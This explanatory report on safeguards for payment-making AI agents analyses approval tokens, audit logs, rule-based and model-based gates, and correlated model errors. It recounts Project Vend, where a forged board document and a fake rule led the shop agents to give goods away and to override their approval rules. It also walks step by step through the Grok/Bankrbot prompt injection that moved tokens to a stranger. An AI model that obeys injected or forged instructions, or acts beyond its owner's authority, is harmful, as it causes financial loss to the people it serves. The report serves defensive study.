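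This protection makes honest retries harder. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, an approval is used up even if the action fails. A failed payment therefore needs a new approval, and the supplier waits. This is safer than keeping the approval valid when nobody knows whether the money left the account, but it creates pressure to issue new approvals readily.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show that single-use approvals can fail to protect users when the system issues new ones too readily. A user confirms a $500 transfer, which succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent requests the transfer again, the system issues a new single-use approval, and the user pays $1,000 in total. Each approval was used only once, but the user consented to only one payment. Signing does not prevent this either. Ethereum numbers each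 account's transactions, so it rejects a copy of an old one, but it accepts a new transaction that makes the same payment.

The researchers tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. In 10,152 runs, the agents repeated the request 39.8% of the time. They repeated it in 58% of cases after a lost acknowledgement and in 46% after a timeout. In the earlier AP2 example, ten lost receipts a year cost a company $48,000 if its agent reordered every time. If the agent reordered 58% of the time, the expected cost would be about $28,000.

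Xu and colleagues repair this by keeping a lasting record of the user's decision, separate from any approval issued under it. The record combines the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen. A repeated request finds the existing record and gets no new allowance. Each use then moves through three stages:

- **Issued.** The system has recorded the user's decision, and nobody has acted on it.
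- **Prepared.** An executor has claimed the use and received a reference number for the payment. If two executors try at once, only one succeeds.
- **Committed.** The payment service has returned a receipt with the same reference number.

After a crash between the last two stages, the executor sends the payment again with the same reference number. The payment service recognises the number and returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. The researchers killed and restarted the software at different points in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate payments. The steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

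The guarantee fails if the payment service ignores the reference number, so an owner should check that the service uses it before allowing an agent to retry. The system must also recognise when two differently written requests are for the same payment. In the researchers' tests, it initially missed 13.9% of equivalent pairs, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. A genuine second payment of $500 needs a new confirmation from the user.

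### Records missing from the log

The auditor can review only what reaches the log. When Jing ran the cases one at a time, the log contained a complete record of every action. When several programs wrote to it at once, records disappeared:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| Two | 9.66% |
| Four | 21.93% |
| Eight | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 damaged lines in the log, which the software that reads it skipped without warning. The auditor would never see about 313 of 1,000 records from eight programs, and nothing in the remaining log would show that they were missing.

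Lost records could also undo the protection against using an approval twice. The executor checks the log to see whether an approval has been used, so if the entry is missing, the approval looks unused. Jing did not test the two faults together, but with two writers the log lost about one record in ten, so an attacker would not have to wait long for a chance to reuse an approval.

Jing's repair makes each program lock the log before writing, write its record in one piece and wait until the disk has stored it. In five repetitions with up to eight writers, this reduced the loss to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay would hardly affect an agent that pays a few invoices an hour, but one that makes thousands of small payments might need a database built for many simultaneous writers. A separate health check counts damaged lines so that someone notices them.

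The shared budgets discussed under AP2 need the same care. *AESP* (2026), a proposed set of payment rules for agents, has the policy engine check the remaining budget and reserve the money in one step, with no other request handled in between.

Other developers' logs may be worse than Jing's original one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. A common remedy is a hash chain, where each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. But a chain protects only the records added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

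*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. A company can get an outside record from its bank or from the blockchain. If the auditor compares every outgoing payment in that record with the log of approvals, it can spot a payment that had no approval, even if the executor never recorded it.

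### Fixed rules or a model as the gate

Jing's gate makes no model calls, so its decisions cost almost nothing. The three language models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, or $66 a day for 300 decisions. Unlike the models, the gate also always returns the same decision for the same action under the same rules.

*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into fixed rules, compares such a gate with a language model doing the same job. Agents completed tasks about equally well under either, but the model made the average run 74% longer. With a smaller model that a company could run on its own machines, agents completed 16% of tasks in all five attempts, half the rate with the fixed gate. In the main attack test, agents tried to carry out the attacker's action 122 times, and the fixed gate blocked it every time.

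However well it is written, a fixed rule cannot separate two actions that look identical to it. The same command can copy data to a company's monitoring service or to a thief. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes actions that look dangerous from actions whose danger depends on intent. On a set consisting mainly of attacks that depend on intent, fixed rules judged 48% of actions correctly, and four language models judged about 84% to 85% correctly. Adding more rules raised the rules' score to 56% but did not improve it in the categories where intent matters most. Yang, like Jing, is a single author testing his own system on his own benchmark, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

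Combining the two reduces missed attacks but creates more false alarms. An earlier paper on the same system, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), added a language model to its fixed rules and tested the combination on two sets of actions. Converted to 1,000 actions of each kind, the results were:

| | Fixed rules alone | Rules and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 54 to 64 | 3 to 8 |
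| Harmless actions flagged | 21 to 23 | 48 to 90 |

The model took an average of 1.6 seconds for each action it judged. That delay and a few extra phone calls to suppliers are tolerable for a $40,000 invoice. For an agent that buys data hundreds of times an hour, the model would have to judge fewer actions, such as only payments to new payees.

The right kind of gate for an account depends on the rule it has to enforce. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) concludes that fixed gates help only when the system's own records are enough to decide whether an action breaks the policy, and the tool would otherwise allow that action. Payment limits and lists of approved payees meet these conditions, but a rule against paying false invoices usually does not.

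The design of *APort Vault* (2026) is closer than Jing's to what an account owner needs. Its developers invited the public to attack an agent that ran a bank, and collected 4,371 attempts. They then replayed the attacks on 14 models, with and without a fixed check before the payment tool, and recorded whether money reached a recipient that the policy did not permit. They were testing their own specification, but they measured completed transfers, so a request for approval does not count as a loss.

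For a high-value account, fixed rules should set binding limits on payees, amounts and repeated payments. A model can then examine the payments that pass and refer doubtful ones to a person, but it should not be able to approve a payment that the rules refuse. Jing suggests a similar combination but has not tested it.

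## An AI manager approving an AI shopkeeper's decisions

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in which one AI agent had to ask another to approve its financial decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first let a single agent, Claudius, run the shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius gave discounts indiscriminately and lost money, so Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. The sums were small, but a company could arrange its payments the same way, with one language model proposing them and another approving them.

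### The agents and their duties

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first phase. In the second, which Anthropic reported on 18 December 2025, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Three agents and some people shared the work:

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Claudius | Finds products, sets prices and deals with customers |
| Seymour Cash | Sets targets, and approves or refuses Claudius's requests |
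| Clothius | Designs and orders custom merchandise |
| People | Check purchases, deliver goods, stock the shelves and step in when the agents go wrong |

Claudius reported to Seymour through a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Seymour told Claudius in a message that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50%. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the shop's software enforced these rules.

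Claudius also gained new tools. It could keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and see what the shop had paid for each item in stock. It could send payment links to collect money before ordering goods. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers directly, so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything.

### What the manager changed

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but Anthropic says Seymour approved such requests about eight times as often, which implies more than 800 approvals.

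Some customers deserve a refund, so the approval rate alone does not show how many unwise requests got through. Suppose Seymour approved 800 of 900 requests, and every refusal was correct. If all 900 requests were unwise, it approved 89% of the unwise requests. If half were reasonable, it approved 350 of the 450 unwise ones, or 78%. It stopped half of the unwise requests only if 700 of the 900 were reasonable.

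Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which meant giving up the revenue entirely. These increases could cancel out the savings from fewer discounts. For example, a hypothetical shop that gives 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10 in a month gives up $400. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give up $40 + $600 = $640.

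Anthropic kept changing the system throughout the experiment, so a comparison of before and after cannot isolate Seymour's effect. Several other changes could have raised profits without a manager:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models | Better sourcing and pricing in honest dealings |
| Purchase costs in the inventory system | Fewer sales at a loss |
| Required research before quoting | Higher prices and more realistic delivery times |
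| Payment links | Less risk of ordering goods for customers who never pay |
| Clothius | Profitable merchandise, and more time for Claudius to sell food and drink |
| Better instructions | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Employees tired of haggling | Less pressure on Claudius for deals |

Anthropic counts the required research among its most effective changes and says the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also gives more credit to procedures and tools than to Seymour. It describes a chart with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent weekly profits from October. Seymour's share of the 80% fall is unknown. Measuring it would have required running the same shop with and without Seymour, with the same model, tools and instructions.

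### An onion contract and a disputed election

Seymour also failed to catch some of Claudius's mistakes. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to set a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Neither agent objected, and Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop and the customer would settle any difference between that price and the January price in cash. A 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

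Having a manager may even make an agent less careful. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway.

Claudius also became confused about who the CEO was. While employees were voting on a name for the new agent, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the people running the experiment had to restore Seymour to the post. Requiring approval offers little protection if the agent that needs it can also decide who gives it.

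### The Wall Street Journal trial

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal began a three-week trial in its newsroom. The paper's columnist Joanna Stern described it in an article also published in the Greek newspaper To Vima. For the first week, Claudius ran alone on the older model. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, it started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

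Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it declared a free-for-all. Another persuaded Claudius to stop charging altogether by citing a fake company rule. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. A limit on purchases could not prevent the losses from giving goods away, because the shop already had those goods.

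Anthropic then introduced Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour together. At first, Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long returned with a forged company document and forged board minutes. In the minutes, the board suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything became free again.

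Anthropic and Andon Labs, the start-up that built the system, suggested that Claudius had accumulated too much conversation to keep track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains why the manager didn't verify the minutes. Seymour could have asked a person at Anthropic whether the board existed.

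### Why a second model can be a weak check

Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it had many of the same blind spots. The company suspects that training the models to be helpful led both agents to treat customers as friends, and giving Seymour the title of CEO did not remove that tendency.

The two agents also shared much of their information. Seymour received the forged minutes through the agent it was supposed to check. Even an approver with better judgement can fail if it sees only a misleading description of what it is approving. Both agents could also drift off task in long conversations, and staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

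An approver may also defer to work that looks finished. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In another case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. These are individual cases, so they do not show how often deference causes errors.

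Finally, a customer can keep rewording a refused request until a model approves it. Suppose a manager refuses an unwise request 90% of the time and decides independently on each new wording. The chance that it approves at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To limit these retries, an owner can have the software send the request to a person after the second refusal.

### Errors that different models share

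Replacing Seymour with another company's model would probably help less than an owner might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guesses among the wrong answers would match a third of the time.

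The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. The researchers also used some models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A manager that reviews a similar model's proposals could make the same kind of error.

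Adding more models does not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

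9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The figure for the human annotators on the same task was 5.79. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while Kohli calculated that independent judges would all be wrong on less than one, on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

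Newer models still tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

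The common-cause formula, c + (1 − c)p², can show what this would mean for an approver. With an error rate of 8%, two independent judges would both err in 0.08² = 0.64% of cases, and 7.7 times that is about 4.9%. The values that fit these rates are c = 0.0482 for the common cause and p = 0.0334 for each judge's own errors:

- one judge errs: 0.0482 + 0.9518 × 0.0334 ≈ 0.080
- both judges err: 0.0482 + 0.9518 × 0.0334² ≈ 0.049

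If these rates applied to 1,000 bad payments, one judge would approve 80. Requiring approval from two judges would reduce this to 49, or to about 6 if their errors were independent. The models in this test compared written answers and nobody tried to deceive them, so the figures for real payments could be quite different.

How an owner combines the decisions also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A majority vote would override a lone correct objection to a payment. Letting any refusal stop a payment would prevent that, but any of the 15 models could then block a good payment by mistake.

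### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures into 14 kinds in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues developed the taxonomy by closely analysing 150 records of agents at work, then applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. The shop had failures in all three groups. Claudius's power to announce a new CEO was a design fault, and the overnight conversations were a breakdown between agents. The onion contract fits the last group, because neither agent checked whether it was legal.

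A manager can still reduce the spread of errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and unchecked, but 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked their results. Compared with a single agent, teams performed up to 80.8% better on financial analysis but up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. The tests measured performance on ordinary work, not resistance to forged documents, so they support using a coordinator to catch honest mistakes more than to stop fraud.

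*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), another taxonomy, warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy. Seymour's 100 or more refusals could have misled an owner who never saw the approvals.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three failures according to the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would benefit them. In collusion, agents cooperate where their owners do not want them to, as when competing sellers keep prices high.

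The manager approved the shop's worst decisions, which it was supposed to stop, but Anthropic's account gives no sign that it colluded with the shopkeeper against the shop. Both agents were supposed to make a profit, and both accepted the same false information. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar agents separately from collusion, as a risk that does not depend on the agents' goals.

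The distinction affects the remedy. An owner worried about collusion can restrict private messages between agents and change which agent reviews which payment. Neither step helps much if every available reviewer would believe the same forged minutes. Collusion is still a practical concern, since agents meant to be isolated from one another cooperated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

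### Restoring independence

An owner can make a second check more independent by using a different kind of model, giving the approver its own information, or putting some limits in fixed code. The most direct evidence is for using a different kind of model, but changing the supplier may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's models. The average correlation between leading models and small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07.

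But the small models were right only about 66% of the time. The table combines the reported averages, assuming that every approver must consent to a payment and that each approver errs equally often on good and bad payments.

| Approvers | Bad payments approved, per 1,000 | Good payments refused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One leading model | 80 | 80 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 49 | 111 |
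| One leading model and one small open-weight model | 36 | 384 |

The small model would stop 13 more bad payments than a second leading model, but would also block 273 more good ones. A larger open-weight model would probably block fewer good payments, though it might share more errors with the leading model. In the same study, a majority vote of 11 mixed models scored 91.5% on one set of questions, below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second set, the mixed group scored higher, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

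Agents can also be too different to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of an older model to make way for emergency vehicles, one by American driving conventions and the other by Indian ones. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two payment agents could similarly disagree over whether an invoice dated 05/06 is from May or June. The owner should set one format for dates, amounts and account numbers, but let each agent make its own judgement.

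Giving the manager its own sources of information would have dealt more directly with the forged minutes. The wholesaler's approving agent, for example, should take a supplier's account number from the company's records rather than from the invoice agent's summary, and should decide before seeing the invoice agent's arguments. The evidence for this is less direct, because Anthropic did not test a manager with its own sources. But the shop improved when Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better models or reliable source material rather than a consensus of models.

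Fixed rules would have helped most with the giveaways. If the shop's software had blocked any price below cost, the agents couldn't have made everything free, even after accepting the forged minutes. Jing's tests support putting such limits outside the models. The rule would need to cover refunds and store credits as well as prices, and only a person with a separate login should be able to change it. The onion contract would still have needed a reviewer who knew the law.

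An owner can test how independent two approvers are by sending them bad requests and counting how many both approve. At the error rates above, two leading models would both approve about 10 of 200 such requests, compared with about one if their errors were independent. Counting how often the approvers disagree in ordinary work can be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues raised the share of cases that exploited a weakness common to some of the judges. The correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so they looked more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable. The test requests should therefore include forged documents and repeated appeals like those that defeated Seymour.

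## One agent's words taken as another's order

On 4 May 2026, a trading agent called Bankrbot treated a public post by the chatbot Grok as a payment order and sent a stranger 3 billion DRB tokens, which press reports valued at $150,000 to $200,000. Grok had passed on an outsider's text, as Claudius did with the forged minutes that Seymour accepted in the newsroom trial. But Bankrbot could make a payment that no bank would reverse.

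### Grok, Bankrbot and the wallet

Grok, from the AI company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. It writes text and cannot make payments. Bankrbot, an agent from the company Bankr, turns plain-language requests into trades and transfers, including requests posted on X.

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money.

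Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* reports that Bankrbot had also created the DRB token, after interpreting a message as an order to launch one. The wallet labelled as Grok's later held 3 billion of the tokens.

Press reports reconstruct the theft in five steps:

1. Someone sent Grok's wallet a free Bankr Club membership token, which reportedly widened what the wallet could do through Bankr.
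2. The sender posted a message to Grok on X that contained a hidden payment instruction.
3. Grok's public reply restated the instruction in plain language and addressed it to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot took the reply as an order from the wallet's owner, obtained a signature and sent the tokens.
5. The recipient moved the tokens to another wallet and sold them, and the sender's X account disappeared within minutes.

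### What the evidence establishes

The strongest evidence is the public ledger of Base, the blockchain that carried the payment. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives the transaction's identifier, its block number and the recipient's address, so anyone can check them. The ledger records the amount in tokens, not dollars, so estimates of the loss differ. At John's figure of $174,000, each token was worth about $0.000058.

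The ledger doesn't record why Bankrbot sent the payment. The main source for the reason is Bankr, which said that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue a transfer instruction. The company had some interest in stressing Grok's part. But 0xDeployer also admitted that an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, and that Bankr's developers had left out the block when they rewrote the agent. This admission is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

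| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion DRB left the wallet | Base's ledger and Bankrbot's own post | Established |
| Bankrbot acted on an instruction that Grok produced after a prompt injection | Bankr's statements | Strong |
| The membership token widened the wallet's permissions | Commentators and a security firm | Plausible, but not confirmed by Bankr |
| The hidden message had a particular form and wording | Posts by onlookers | Weak, because the sender deleted the message |
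| About 80% of the money came back | Bankr's statements and a security firm | Probable, though the exact share is uncertain |

John also reports that Grok confirmed the attack on X. This adds little evidence, since a chatbot explaining its own behaviour may only be repeating what other people have posted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) describes nearly every step as alleged, which fits the evidence better than some confident press accounts do.

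Accounts of the membership token show how an inference can come to be stated as fact. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes the wider permissions only as reported. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, states outright that the token let the wallet bypass its standard transfer limits. She works for Giskard, which sells security tests for agents.

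Another possibility is that the gift let Bankrbot accept orders posted on X without raising any limit. In HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a copy of Bankr's documentation from June 2026, users without a subscription can make transfers on Bankr's website, but Bankrbot ignores their posts on X. The gift may have removed that restriction if similar rules applied in May and it counted as a membership. However, the same copy describes the original Club tokens as collectibles that do not grant membership. Bankr may have adopted that rule because of the theft, or the popular account of the gift may be wrong.

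### The return of the money

Bankr said that 80% of the funds had come back and that it would discuss the rest with the DRB community. According to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, the security firm SlowMist put the share at 80% to 88%, repaid in other cryptocurrencies. On a loss of $174,000, that leaves about $21,000 to $35,000 missing.

Some reports describe the part that was not returned as an informal bug bounty, a reward for revealing a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the whole affair theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. The recovery therefore seems to have depended on identifying him, which an owner cannot count on being able to do.

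### Why the thief did not need a key

Nobody stole a key on 4 May. The wallet's usual signing system produced the signature because Bankrbot asked for it.

Sources disagree about who held the key. Bankr said it did not have custody or "hold keys". BitcoinWorld, summarising SlowMist's report, calls the wallet custodial, meaning a company keeps the key for the user. A commentator quoted by Cryptoast says Bankr had operational control. These descriptions may be compatible, because Privy says it creates the wallets behind Bankrbot. Privy could store the key while Bankr's software has permission to request signatures, and the thief needed only that permission.

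Stronger custody alone would not have stopped the payment. Privy may already have used a secure enclave to sign for Grok's wallet, and an enclave signs any properly authenticated request. Splitting the key among several machines would not have helped if each machine signed whatever Bankrbot requested. Guardian's governor might have refused the transfer, but only because of its spending rules.

Grok and Bankrbot divided the work as the wholesaler's two agents did in the simplest arrangement. Grok produced the order and Bankrbot carried it out, but neither had the job of refusing a bad order. The effective threshold was one, since anybody who could get Grok to post the right words could spend from the wallet.

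### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its own authority on the outsider's behalf. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder that also contained the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

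| Element | Hardy's compiler | The payment of 4 May |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | Bankrbot |
| The deputy's authority | Permission to write in the protected folder | Ability to have payments from Grok's wallet signed |
| Outsider | A customer with no right to change the bills | An X user with no right to spend the tokens |
| What the outsider supplied | The billing file's name | A hidden instruction, which Grok restated |
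| What the system checked | Whether the compiler could write there | Whether the order came from Grok's account |
| What nobody checked | Whether the customer could write there | Whether the wallet's owner had decided to pay |
| Damage | Lost billing records | Lost tokens |

BitcoinWorld reports that SlowMist blamed insufficient checks of the user's identity or intent. The post did come from Grok's account, so a stricter identity check would not have helped, but Grok did not intend to order a payment. Grok was also a confused deputy, because it posted a stranger's words with its own account's authority. It had no reason to treat its reply as a payment, and Bankrbot had no sign that the order came from someone else.

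Hardy's remedy was to have the customer hand over a permission along with the file's name. The compiler would use its own permission to write the statistics and the customer's permission to write the debugging output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have none to hand over, so the write would fail. In the wallet's case, an order would have to carry the owner's permission to spend, which the stranger did not have.

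### Experiments with several agents

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured how often hostile content could take control of a group of agents. They tested several software frameworks in which a coordinating agent assigns work to others, such as one that reads web pages and one that runs programs. They exposed the reading agent to hostile text and recorded whether the group then ran harmful code.

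When the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks through web pages succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the coordinator. With some combinations of model and coordinator, the attacks succeeded every time. The attacks also worked when the individual agents, acting alone, resisted prompt injection or refused harmful actions.

That last result matters most for the Grok case. Separate tests would have shown Grok restating a message and Bankrbot obeying the account that controlled the wallet. Each agent could have passed, so an owner has to test the whole path from an outsider's text to a payment. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure rates may not apply to newer models, but using a better model does not change which agent's messages the others accept as orders.

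Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed more open-ended behaviour. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, chat accounts, files and the ability to run commands. In some of the eleven documented cases, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The researchers looked for failures but did not measure how common they are, so the study gives no rate to compare with Triedman's.

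### The breach of 14 wallets

A different theft followed two weeks later. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. It suspended swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to repay all losses (Bitcoinist, 2026). The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) put the loss at $170,000 or more. SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, identified three addresses linked to the attacker holding $440,000 in total, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

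In a post of 20 May, which The Merkle reproduces, Yu attributed the breach to the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. He took this explanation from a reply by Bankrbot's own account. It is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote the reply. If the agent did, it may be only a language model's guess, based on the well-known theft of 4 May. The Merkle also describes hidden instructions much like those in reports of the earlier case, so it may have mixed up the two.

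Other evidence points to stolen keys or another fault in custody. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost his ether (ETH) but not his other tokens, and saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets and create new ones with new recovery phrases on a clean device. A new phrase protects against someone who has the old key, but not against an agent that obeys the wrong messages. But Bankr may have given this advice as a precaution before it knew the cause.

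The Grok explanation also does not account for how the attacker reached 14 other wallets, since an order from Grok's account should affect only Grok's wallet. Bankr had also restored its block on Grok's replies by then. A custody fault therefore seems more likely, but the evidence is inconclusive, and Bankr is not known to have published a final post-mortem. The cause matters to the owners because limits on what the agent may request would not stop a thief who has a copied key.

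### Signed delegation

After the theft of 4 May, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on X replies. The block closes the path that the thief used, but it covers only Grok. Another chatbot with an X account and a Bankr wallet could still repeat a stranger's hidden instruction. Bankr had also left its earlier block out of a new version of Bankrbot without anyone noticing. A routine test that posted a payment order from Grok's account and checked that Bankrbot refused it would have caught the omission before the new version went live.

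CryptoSlate suggests screening Grok's replies for text that looks like a command. That could help, but Bankr does not run Grok and cannot rely on xAI to screen every reply. The commentator in Cryptoast proposes the more basic change of no longer building systems that accept a language model's text as permission to move money.

With signed delegation, as in AP2's open mandates, the owner signs limits on what an agent may pay, and fixed code checks payments against those limits. The agent can then request a payment in a message, but the permission comes from the owner's signature.

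Suppose the wholesaler signs a delegation that lets the invoice agent pay supplier A up to $5,000 by Friday. The invoice agent may pass the job to another agent with a limit of $500, but it cannot pass on more authority than it received.

The signature has to record a decision by the owner. If xAI's software had automatically signed every reply that Grok posted, Bankrbot would have received a valid signature on the thief's order. The signature would have proved only that the order came from Grok, which was already clear from the post.

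### Limits an outsider cannot raise

On a blockchain, anyone can send a token to any address, and the recipient usually cannot refuse it. A wallet's permissions should therefore never depend only on which tokens it holds. If the gift did widen the permissions of Grok's wallet, an outsider made a change that should have required the owner's consent.

Paid membership reduces this risk but may not remove it. According to the June documentation, users subscribe by asking Bankr's agent in chat, and the agent pays from the user's wallet. An outsider who can already give the agent orders through one channel might therefore have it buy access to other channels. Requiring the owner to approve the purchase separately would prevent this.

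Spending limits would have reduced the loss whatever the token did. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, a help page from August 2026, gives default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day. With those limits in force, Bankr would have refused the transfer of 4 May, and a thief would have needed 348 days to take $174,000. The page does not give the date when Bankr introduced the limits.

The defaults matter because nobody administered Grok's wallet. Bankr also offers a list of permitted recipients, which could have stopped even a small payment to a stranger, but the list is off by default. Limits also help when there is no attacker. John recalls an agent, built by an OpenAI developer, that sent its entire $250,000 holding to a stranger because of a coding error.

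An owner should set such limits in the wallet's controls rather than in a conversation with the agent. Bankr's agent saves preferences from earlier chats as notes and applies them on every channel, including X. The documentation's example is an instruction never to ask for confirmation of trades under $50. The agent maintains these notes itself, so text that deceives it might also change them. A limit in the wallet's security settings applies regardless of what is in the notes.

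### Separating reading from planning

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is fixed code that runs a program one step at a time. Suppose the wholesaler's owner asks an agent to pay supplier A's latest invoice:

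1. **Planning.** The planning model sees the owner's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. **Reading.** A separate model reads the invoice and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools, so it cannot pay anyone.
3. **Tracking.** The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
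4. **Checking.** Before the payment, the interpreter applies the owner's rules. One rule might require the account number to come from the company's own records rather than from an invoice.

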